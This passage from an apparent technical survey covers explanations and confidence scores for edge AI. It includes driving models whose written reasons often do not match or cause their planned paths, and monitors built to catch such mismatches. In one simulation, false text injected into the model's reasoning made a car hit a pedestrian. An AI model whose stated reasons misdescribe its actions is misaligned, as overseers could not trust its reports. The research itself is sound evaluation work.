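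Even an exact gradient might not explain why the planner produced a path. The rules shape the planner during training, but the planner does not use them while driving. A high collision score therefore means that the planned path is sensitive to the collision rule, not that the planner evaluated a possible collision and selected a path to avoid it. Ye and colleagues check whether high scores precede real risks in simulation, which is a good test of the scores as warnings but a weak test of them as explanations.

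Inputs also change after release. Lenses get dirty, a factory switches to glossier plastic, and winter cools every pump. Explanations that depend on stored data can then go out of date even if the model still works. If the recordings that SHAP uses for comparison all come from the summer, it may list an ordinary winter temperature among the main causes of an alarm just because it differs from summer temperatures.

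### Reasons written by the model

Some newer systems for vehicles and robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and output a movement and a short text giving the reasons for it. The text and the movement can conflict. In an example from *NaviDriveVLM* (Tao, Taghavi and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained for driving generated text at a stop sign saying that the car should maintain its speed, but the path it planned slowed the car by more than half.

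NVIDIA describes one widely studied design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model reads images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, and then generates a sentence piece by piece, such as "slow down because the car ahead is braking". A second network, called the action expert, has access to the internal values that the first network computed for the images, the motion and the sentence. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into a path of 64 points, which covers the next 6.4 seconds. The whole process took 99 milliseconds in a test vehicle. In terms of probabilities:

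p(text, path | scene) = p(text | scene) · p(path | text, scene)

The last term allows the path to depend directly on the scene as well as on the text, so the text need not have caused the path. At a red light, the model could write "stop for the red light" and separately plan to brake because of the same red pixels. The text and path would then agree even if the text had no effect on the action expert. Using two separate models does not solve this. Tao and colleagues use a large model to write the reasons and a small one to drive, but the small one receives a camera image as well as the text.

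NVIDIA tried to make the model's sentence match its path through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and training favours those that earn a reward. Software translated each path into simple labels for speed and steering and compared them with the sentence. A match on both earned 1 and anything else earned 0. NVIDIA reports that this stage of training improved consistency by 37%. However, a sentence that merely agrees with the path earns the same reward as one that guided it.

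In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where an annotator found the text no better, so improved driving did not show that the stated reasons had improved.

### Editing the text to see whether the car responds

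Researchers can test whether a driving model's text affects the path it plans. After the model writes its text, they replace it with different text and compute the path again, using the same images and random starting numbers. If the text does affect the path, inserting a mention of a pedestrian should make the model brake even on an empty road.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested in a driving simulator whether changing a model's text changed its planned path. Feeding each model's own text back in, as a control, did not move the path at all. The study then tested ORION, whose stated intentions had matched its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, and found that the text affected its driving regardless of what the text meant. One of ORION's own texts about braking shortened the planned path by an average of 0.437 metres over three seconds. The same words in random order shortened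 it by 0.429 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.846 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, responded to the meaning of the text. A sentence about a car ahead shortened its path by 0.391 metres over two seconds, while an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. When the researchers repeated the sentence about the car at every step, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. These effects would probably be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo had not trained on the simulator's images and may have relied on the text more than usual.

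If text actually influences how a car drives, false text can cause driving errors. Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the curb and repeatedly told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped without the false text. The same text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues used recordings of real driving in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They also ran each model on a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the resulting shift in the path, so that sensitivity to wording would not count as sensitivity to meaning. The first two columns show the average shift that remained. For comparison, the last column shows the shift after blanking the cameras.

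| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.667 m | 0.261 m | 2.58 m |
| ORION | 0.178 m | −0.018 m | 2.41 m |

The two studies found similar results for ORION and Alpamayo 1.5. In the table, deleting the text Alpamayo 1.5 produced changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did. The model partly follows a false sentence, but it seems able to drive much the same without any text. The public version of Alpamayo-R1, which both teams describe as lacking the reinforcement learning stage, responded less to the meaning of its text. The reward used in that stage may have strengthened the link between text and path, although Alpamayo 1.5 also had more training data and a stronger language model.

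Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove objects that the models had named as reasons. The new texts no longer mentioned those objects, so the stated reasons depended on what was in view. However, the new paths did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

### How often reasons and driving agree

Manalu and colleagues found that when AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss.

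That figure probably underrates Alpamayo, because it depends on whether the path ends to the left or right of where it began. In one scene from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5 announced a nudge to the left around a trash bin, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right because the road curved right. Measured from the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, as announced. AutoVLA's stated moves ended much further to the side, so a bend in the road was less likely to hide them. But AutoVLA's high score isn't evidence of faithfulness, because rewriting its decision had less effect than deleting its text.

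Yu and colleagues provide a better estimate by having people judge 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. The judges rejected 50 of the texts, 43 of them for citing something the images did not support, such as a car ahead that was in the next lane. Of the 100 sound texts, 26 did not match the path, which left 74 of the 150 pairs with both a sound text and a matching path. The judges found 61 of the 75 texts about keeping the lane sound, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so the rates in everyday driving may differ. NVIDIA has also since released a newer model.

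Seven of the 26 paths that did not match their explanations were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that did. A mismatch can therefore warn that a path may be unsafe, even if nobody knows whether the explanation caused the path.

Bad weather can change the text as well. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog, darkness or glare to images from 1,996 driving scenes. Depending on the disturbance, between 17% and 53% of Alpamayo-R1's sentences changed by at least one word. The path moved roughly 2.7 metres per point when the sentence changed and 0.5 metres when it stayed the same. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest using such changes as an alarm. But a car in fog has no clear image of the same moment for comparison, and the fog may have altered the text and the path independently.

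In *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), models' scores on causal questions had no significant correlation with the accuracy of their planned driving paths. *CausalDriveBench* tested 13 models on which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those objects changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance.

### What a maker can check before release

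A maker can avoid much of the trouble with heat maps by computing them from the exact model file that will run on the device. It can then compare each map with the original model's map for the same picture, and look closely at pictures where the predicted class changed, because a good average may hide these cases.

The choice of network also matters. Rabbi and colleagues recommend DenseNet161 where explanations are important, but it has about 29 million weights. Even at four bits each, these would take more than 14 megabytes, so the advice may help the maker of a vehicle computer but not of a microcontroller camera. Another option is to train for stable maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a method that runs each training picture through a simulated quantised model and a full-precision copy, and penalises differences between their maps. In its simplest version, training minimises:

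total error = classification error + 0.1 · map difference

As with stability scores, blank maps would do perfectly, so the maker still needs a separate test of faithfulness.

For models that write their reasons, the maker can repeat the editing tests on the finished system, using a paraphrase as a control. Training rewards alone are not enough. *Commit2Drive* (2026) points out that most methods encourage the text and the driving to agree, but firm guarantees come mainly from rule-based software outside the model.

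### What a device can check while running

A device can store its model's version with every explanation, which takes only a few bytes. It can also test a heat map by blurring the brightest area and running the model again. In the plastics factory, the extra run would take about 120 milliseconds and would be needed only for rejected parts. If the defect score stays high, the map has missed something that contributes to the score, and the camera can withhold the map. A drop in the score is weaker evidence that the map is right, because the blur itself may affect the score, as LIME's grey patches may.

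Checking sentences is harder. Yu and colleagues tested monitors that compare Alpamayo's text with its path. The best monitor used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and a detailed map, which supplied the path's position relative to the lane. This monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. But Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and most of the language models took seconds to judge one. Only Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, came close to keeping up, at 0.102 seconds. It caught 23 mismatches but raised 22 false alarms, and it ran on a remote server. A small model on the researchers' own data-centre graphics card took about 30 seconds.

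With the small model, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Yu and colleagues suggest a strict threshold if the car would respond to an alarm with an emergency manoeuvre, and a loose one if it would only save the plan for later review. Neither setting would catch a path that faithfully follows a bad reason. People had removed the unsound texts by hand before the test.

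Yu and colleagues also describe a robot system by Wu and colleagues that generates several possible movements, simulates the result of each and carries out one that fits the robot's written plan. The system enforces the plan as an instruction, so it no longer matters whether the plan caused the original movement.

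## Confidence scores and abstention in place of reasons

Explanations take time and memory to produce, and they can misdescribe what the device computed. A maker can instead tell people how likely a decision is to be right. Most classifiers already produce a number for this. Their last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores for the classes into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these serves as the model's confidence. An inspector who sees "defective, 60%" knows to check the part again, but not where the defect might be. The device can also use this number to abstain (hold back its decision) when confidence is low.

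### Measuring calibration

A confidence score helps only if it matches how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p:

P(decision is right | confidence = p) = p

Suppose a camera makes 100 decisions at 90% confidence and 80 of them are right. The gap is 10 percentage points, and the camera is overconfident. To combine such gaps, engineers sort decisions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

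ECE = Σ (decisions in bin / all decisions) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

If the camera makes another 300 decisions at 99% confidence and gets 297 right, that bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE is then 100/400 × 10 = 2.5 points.

A low ECE can hide problems. Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) point out in *QUTE* that neural networks make most predictions with high confidence, so a few bins dominate the result, and that ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A camera that gave every part the same confidence score, equal to its average accuracy on the test images, would have an ECE of zero on those images, but its scores would not help anyone decide which parts to check.

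Calibration also depends on how common the fault is. In testing, 98% of the parts rejected by the top camera in the plastics factory were defective. On a line with one defective part in a hundred, only about a third of the rejected parts would be. Engineers who know the real defect rate can correct the confidence score by converting it to odds, the chance of a defect divided by the chance of none. A confidence of 98% is odds of 49. Multiplying by the odds of a defect on the line (1/99) and dividing by those in the test set (451/412) gives odds of 0.45, or a probability of 31%.

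### Temperature scaling

The cheapest general correction divides every raw score z by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature (T) above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. With two classes and raw scores of 2.2 and 0, the confidence is 90% at T = 1 and 80% at T = 1.59. Engineers choose T using labelled examples held out of training. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change. The device stores only one more number.

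In *Improved Decision Module Selection for Hierarchical Inference in Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Behera, Morabito and colleagues (2024) applied this to a 311-kilobyte image classifier with 85% accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.7 points to 0.6.

### Several predictions from one network

Another approach is to train several networks from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. When their predictions differ, the average is less extreme. A microcontroller runs the networks one after another, so two networks take about twice as long as one. Early-exit ensembles avoid this by adding outputs at intermediate layers, so that one run produces several predictions. These outputs need extra layers, which take up memory.

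Ghanathe and Wilton used early exits only during training. Their method, QUTE, copies weights from the early exits into small output blocks at the end of the network, then deletes the exits and averages the blocks. They tested it on a board with 64 kilobytes of working memory and 256 of program storage:

| Method | Spoken commands | Small colour pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.8 kB, 161 ms | 187.5 kB, 291 ms |
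| Two separate networks | 111.3 kB, 321 ms | does not fit |
| Early-exit ensemble | 157.7 kB, 376 ms | does not fit |
| QUTE | 93.0 kB, 173 ms | 201.0 kB, 298 ms |

On the pictures, QUTE reduced the ECE from 4.9 points to 2.5 and took 2% more time. On handwritten digits, the ECE rose from 1.4 to 2.6, although two other measures of the probabilities improved.

In *UR2M*, Jia, Kwon and colleagues trained a network for wearable sensors to output two numbers, α and β, that grow with the evidence for and against an event. The network's uncertainty is 2/(α + β), which is 1 when there is no evidence (α = β = 1) and 0.1 when the two numbers add up to 20. If uncertainty is low enough at an early exit, the device skips the remaining layers. On one microcontroller, this used 49 kilobytes of working memory and took as little as 83 milliseconds, compared with 717 for an ensemble of five networks. The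 83-millisecond figure is for the loosest threshold, at which every reading leaves at the first exit, whatever its uncertainty. Without early exits, the method was still about 4.6 times faster than the alternatives.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Softmax divides 100% among the classes a model was trained on, with no option for "none of these". Ghanathe and Wilton showed pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. In comparisons between a correctly classified digit and a piece of clothing, the plain network gave the digit higher confidence only 7% of the time, so a confidence threshold would have accepted the clothing and rejected the digits. With QUTE, the figure was 84%.

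Confidence scores also become unreliable when familiar objects appear in bad conditions. Ghanathe and Wilton tested four sizes of the same image network on clean pictures and on versions with fog, noise, blur and other damage. The largest network's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, and its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 5.6 points to 42.6. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 72% to 20%, but its ECE rose only to 28.0. Fog lowered the small network's average confidence by 30% and the large one's by 11%. Small models therefore have an advantage on damaged images, but confidence scores with an ECE of 28 points are still far too unreliable to act on.

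Temperature scaling does not solve this, because engineers choose the temperature using clean pictures. On fogged digits, a temperature-scaled ensemble had a median confidence of 99%, compared with 51% for QUTE.

A device can also look for signs of a problem inside the network. In *SNAP-UQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) added small predictors that estimate a layer's output from the layer before it, and treated large errors as a sign of an unusual input. In a stream of digit images that became corrupted, this method flagged the corruption after a median of 24 images, compared with 42 for ordinary confidence scores. The paper lists the image classifier with the predictors as smaller and faster than the plain one, at 178 milliseconds instead of 260, but extra computation cannot produce those gains by itself. The two versions also differed in other code, so the figures do not isolate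 the predictors' effect on size and speed.

### Distance from the training data

A more direct check measures how far an input lies from the data the model learned from. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how measurements normally vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of measurements, μ is their usual average, and Σ is a table of how much they vary and how strongly they are related. Suppose a pump's temperature and vibration have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, D² is about 1. If temperature is one standard deviation above average and vibration is one below, D² is 20, even though neither reading is unusual by itself.

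*Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing* (Angioli, Persson and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to detect faults in toy cars from their sound. A network with fixed weights turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the microcontroller computes how far the list lies from those of healthy cars. The model occupies 24 kilobytes, and each inference takes 0.32 milliseconds. Given one faulty and one healthy recording, it ranks the faulty one as more unusual about 87% of the time, so a single alarm is still weak evidence of a fault. Angioli and colleagues note that the distance splits into contributions along separate directions, which could support explanations. But each direction mixes many internal values, so a technician would need further work to connect it to a specific fault, such as a loose wheel.

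The delay depends heavily on the chip. *Vmem-φ* (2026) describes a monitor that uses similar distances and must score each frame within 50 milliseconds. Every Cortex-M4F chip tested met this limit, but a Cortex-M3, which handles decimal numbers in software, took up to 247 milliseconds.

Other distance methods can need more memory than a local device has. Nearest-neighbour methods compare an input with individual training examples, and *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) lists having to store all of those examples as a limitation. An infrared sensor in *MAUPITI* (2026) has only 16 kilobytes of data memory and stores one average, or prototype, for each of five classes. At 64 numbers of four bytes each, the five prototypes take 1.28 kilobytes, whereas 1,000 examples would take 256 kilobytes. The sensor already finds the nearest prototype to choose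 a class, so it could also use that distance as a warning with almost no extra computation or memory.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *FedCF* (2025) sets out the common "split" version. Engineers take n labelled examples that the model did not train on and compute a score for each, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct class. To be right at least 1 − α of the time, they set a limit q at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), counting from the smallest and rounding up. For a new input, the device lists every class whose score is at most q:

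P(correct class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the device lists every class with a probability of at least 0.3. A plastic part with 0.5 for "stained", 0.4 for "sound" and 0.1 for "missing pin" gets the set {stained, sound}, and the device can leave the choice to a person. Building the set takes only one comparison per class. Even with a learned score, the method in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) added only about 3.5 milliseconds on an Intel NUC, though that computer is far more powerful than a microcontroller.

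The guarantee holds regardless of how good the model is, but a poor model produces large sets that rule out little, as *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) notes. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so it can mislead a factory about how well a camera catches defects. If 99% of parts are sound, a camera that always outputs {sound} is right 99% of the time and misses every defect. The guarantee does not apply separately to the decisions the device carries out. Suppose a camera chooses between two classes and acts alone only when it lists one. It lists both classes for 50 of 100 parts, so those sets always contain the correct class. It lists one class for the other 50 and is wrong on 10. Its sets are right for 90% of all parts, but it acts wrongly on 20% of the parts it handles alone.

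The guarantee also requires the examples and the new inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. A dirty lens or a glossier plastic breaks this condition, and the device has no indication that the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *TCUQ*, tried to adapt to changing conditions by having the device update its threshold for abstaining. Their method scores each input by how unsteady the model's recent outputs are and how low its confidence is, and abstains on roughly the most uncertain tenth. Because the device never receives the correct answers, the method controls how often it abstains but not how often it errs. The default settings cap abstentions at 15% in the long run. A camera whose lens stayed dirty for a month would therefore still act on at least 85% of parts, regardless of how many it got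 wrong.

### Choosing when to act

If the confidence scores are calibrated, costs determine the threshold. Acting at confidence p risks an error with probability 1 − p, so the device should refer a case when:

p < 1 − (cost of a referral / cost of an error)

Suppose a camera checks 1,000 parts: 800 at 99% confidence, 150 at 90% and 50 at 60%. Referring a part to a person costs €1, and the person is always right.

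| Rule | Referrals | Errors | Total cost, €5 per error | Total cost, €20 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 0 | 43 | €215 | €860 |
| Refer below 80% | 50 | 23 | €165 | €510 |
| Refer below 95% | 200 | 8 | €240 | €360 |

The formula gives thresholds of 80% and 95% for the two error costs, and these rules have the lowest costs in the table. Behera and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a small device that could send pictures to a large model on a server. With an error cost of 1 and a referral cost of 0.5, the formula gives a threshold of 0.5. That threshold had the lowest cost for the calibrated model, while the uncalibrated model needed 0.55 to make up for its overconfidence.

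When confidence falls below the threshold, the device's options depend on who or what can take over. A factory camera can have the part dropped into a separate bin for an inspector. A connected sensor can use a larger model. A pump monitor that loses its connection at night can only put the pump into a safe state its designers chose in advance, such as running more slowly. Cars are harder because the right threshold for stopping depends on the road. Stopping is usually safe in a car park but can be dangerous on a motorway.

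Referring a case to a person also assumes that people do better on the cases the model finds hard.

### Experiments with confidence and explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested that assumption. They asked 72 people online to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model only gave advice, through a website. Participants made their own predictions, then chose whether to keep them or use the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10".

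Participants who saw the model's confidence score switched to its prediction more often when its confidence was high, while the others switched at about the same rate regardless of confidence. The display improved trust calibration but did not make the final predictions more accurate. People were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and people did worse than the model at every confidence level, so relying on their own judgment when the model was unsure did not help. This result may not carry over to a factory, where an inspector who can pick up a part and turn it over may well judge it better than an unsure model.

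In a second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of the model's confidence score. They switched about as often as people who saw neither, regardless of how reliable the model was. Only nine people took part, far too few to rule out a modest benefit.

In most of the more recent studies, also of systems that only give advice, explanations added little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence had risen. They knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explaining the AI's uncertainty, explaining its verdict, and giving no explanation. Neither kind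 of explanation changed people's confidence or their reported reliance on the AI, but the certainty the AI displayed did affect their confidence. Experts in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations, but the explanations did not change how much advice they accepted.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is the main exception. In a question-answering game, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer, while explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Players could check that evidence themselves. An inspector can similarly check a heat map that highlights a missing pin, but not a bar chart of Shapley values.

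*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of a model's answers more than its stated confidence did. An operator is therefore unlikely to trust a display of "98% defective" for long if the rejected parts keep turning out to be good.

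## How explanations change trust and how the change is measured

Researchers can measure whether an explanation changed someone's trust by asking the person or by observing what the person does, and the two methods often give different results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Reported reliance was even more weakly correlated with how often people used the AI's explanations (0.26). People who made more use of the evidence behind the advice reported relying on the AI less.

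Behaviour is better evidence, but following advice more often is not good in itself. An inspector who accepts every result from a camera is right exactly as often as the camera. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Eight counted how often people agreed with the AI and eight counted how often they switched to its answer, but neither count shows whether the AI was right.

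### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that take correctness into account. Participants first decide alone, then see the advice and decide again.

switching rate = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

keeping rate = correct judgements kept / cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

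Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's correct advice after giving a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Both leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because someone who reached the same answer alone did not need the advice.

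Suppose an inspector and a camera disagree about 40 parts. The camera is right about 30 of them and the inspector about 10. The inspector then sees the camera's verdict, either with or without an explanation:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 21 of 30 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Keeps a correct judgement against wrong advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
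| Correct final decisions | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

With the explanations, accuracy rises by ten percentage points, but the inspector catches half as many of the camera's errors. The explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy.

The gain also depends on the camera staying accurate. If the lens gets dirty and the camera is right about only 10 of the 40 disputed parts, the same rates give 19 correct decisions without explanations and 15 with them. Explanations that helped in testing would then cause more errors, just when the factory most needs an alert inspector.

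*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern in an experiment with AI advice. Explanations with example cases raised the switching rate by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that only listed important features. They also lowered the keeping rate by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ, so the two effects cannot be combined into a net gain or loss.

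Measuring these rates may itself change behaviour. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a step that researchers also use to reduce over-reliance. An operator who sees the camera's decision straight away may therefore resist wrong advice less often than the participants did.

### When there is no advice to accept

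A device that acts alone gives nobody a verdict to accept or reject, and nobody makes a first judgement to compare with it. Researchers can instead count how often a supervisor steps in, separately for wrong and right decisions:

correct intervention rate = wrong decisions stopped or reversed in time / all wrong decisions

needless intervention rate = right decisions stopped or reversed / all right decisions

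Suppose a device makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. A supervisor who never steps in gets the right outcome 98% of the time but catches no errors. Another supervisor stops 12 of the wrong decisions (60%) and 49 of the right ones (5%). If every needless stop spoils a good result, only 943 outcomes are right. The second supervisor is still better if an error does more than about four times as much harm as a needless stop. A useful explanation would help the supervisor stop more of the wrong decisions without stopping more of the right ones. It would have to arrive early enough for the supervisor to act, because a late intervention counts as a missed error.

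People can also switch off the whole device. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) distinguishes advice, which people can judge case by case, from delegated tasks such as autonomous driving, where they must decide whether to trust the whole system.

*AI, Take the Wheel* measured both kinds of reliance in the same people, 23 experienced quiz players. They worked with agents built on large language models too big for an edge device. In one part of the game, the agents could answer on their own and lost points for wrong answers. Teams could mute an agent, but without knowing what it would have answered. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. But only 9% of the mutes came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early, by almost ten questions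 on average. These shares don't fit the paper's other statement that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, so the timing figures are rough. They still suggest that people usually wait for an autonomous system to make damaging mistakes before they switch it off.

### Why explanations change what people do

People may take an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people trusted placebo explanations, which gave no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

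*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested for the same effect in behaviour. The AI gave advice based on several types of data, either as one combined verdict or separately for each type. Adding written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions, meaning correct advice followed or wrong advice overridden, by 2.1 percentage points for combined verdicts and 3.8 for separate ones. The gain came from people following correct advice more often. They did not get better at catching errors. In one comparison, they overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them. This drop could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a fall of up to 31% in the odds of overriding wrong advice. The explanations seem to have made people more likely to follow the AI's advice whether or not it was right, which improves accuracy as long as the AI is usually right.

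The effort of checking an AI's advice also affects trust. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weighed this effort against what was at stake. They relied less on wrong advice when a mistake might mean sending an unprofessional email to their boss than when they only had to judge the mood of a tweet. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long written explanations that sound plausible without examining their accuracy or logic.

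In the quiz game, the researchers measured 57 features of each agent's explanations and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the answer was right and whether players chose it. The best predictors of a right answer were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation addressed the question (76%) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). Players' choices instead followed the presence of quotations (70%) and similarity of wording and meaning (66%). The players were experts, but they were competing live and had little time to examine an argument.

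People also compare an AI's output with what they already believe. In a quiz tournament, teams gave their own answer before seeing answers from two agents. Overall, they missed only 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, but they missed 64.5% when the other agent had repeated their wrong answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. If a heat map highlights a stain that an inspector already suspects, the inspector may therefore accept it without looking at the part again.

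Explanations can also make people more aware of their own limits. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts made predictions for money and could hand any task over to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability, handed over more tasks and made better choices about which ones to hand over. This happened mainly when the explanation showed that the AI's logic differed from their own, which reduced their overconfidence.

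This result is encouraging for small devices because the explanation described the model's general logic and came before the work began. A maker could put something similar in a manual or a training course without using the device's memory. But the experiments measured how well people chose what to delegate, not whether they noticed errors afterwards.

### Pooled results

Explanations can thus make people more careful or more credulous, which may be one reason their average effect is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between possible answers. Its results are in standard deviations, which express the difference between two groups relative to how much individual scores vary.

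People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, across about 4,589 participants. Most of that improvement came from the advice. Explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations over AI advice alone, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.16, across 7,706 participants. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, explanations improve it by just under one point.

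Even this small gain may be an overestimate, because studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger effects. Haag rated each study's risk by looking, for instance, at how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they had left out participants or results. The added gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it could not be distinguished from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure falls to 0.07 and its range includes zero. More research has not changed the estimate much. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) had found the same 0.09 with 16 studies.

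The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, which include heat maps and Shapley values, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. All the figures are for accuracy, which combines the switching and keeping rates, so an average near zero could mean that explanations change neither rate or that they raise one and lower the other.

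Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust across 90 studies. They call this "moderate" in their summary and "weak" in their results, and it is weak on the scale they use. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust with a survey or questionnaire, and the correlation does not show whether the systems deserved that trust. A system's maker could raise its survey score by giving a persuasive explanation of a bad decision.

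*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest analysis of human and AI teams with or without explanations. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence about the effect of explanations than Haag's, because it compares experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants.

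Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on every task. People recognised birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

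In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results therefore provide little evidence about supervising a device that acts alone. They are a reason to test whether a supervisor can judge the device's decisions before giving that person a button to reverse them.

### The argument that explanations cannot calibrate trust

Afroogh and colleagues think that better explanations will not solve the problem. They argue that a faithful explanation of a complex network contains too much detail for a user to follow, while a simple one leaves out or misdescribes what the network did and gives people a false sense of understanding. They add that if a surrogate model matched the original completely, the original would not have been a black box.

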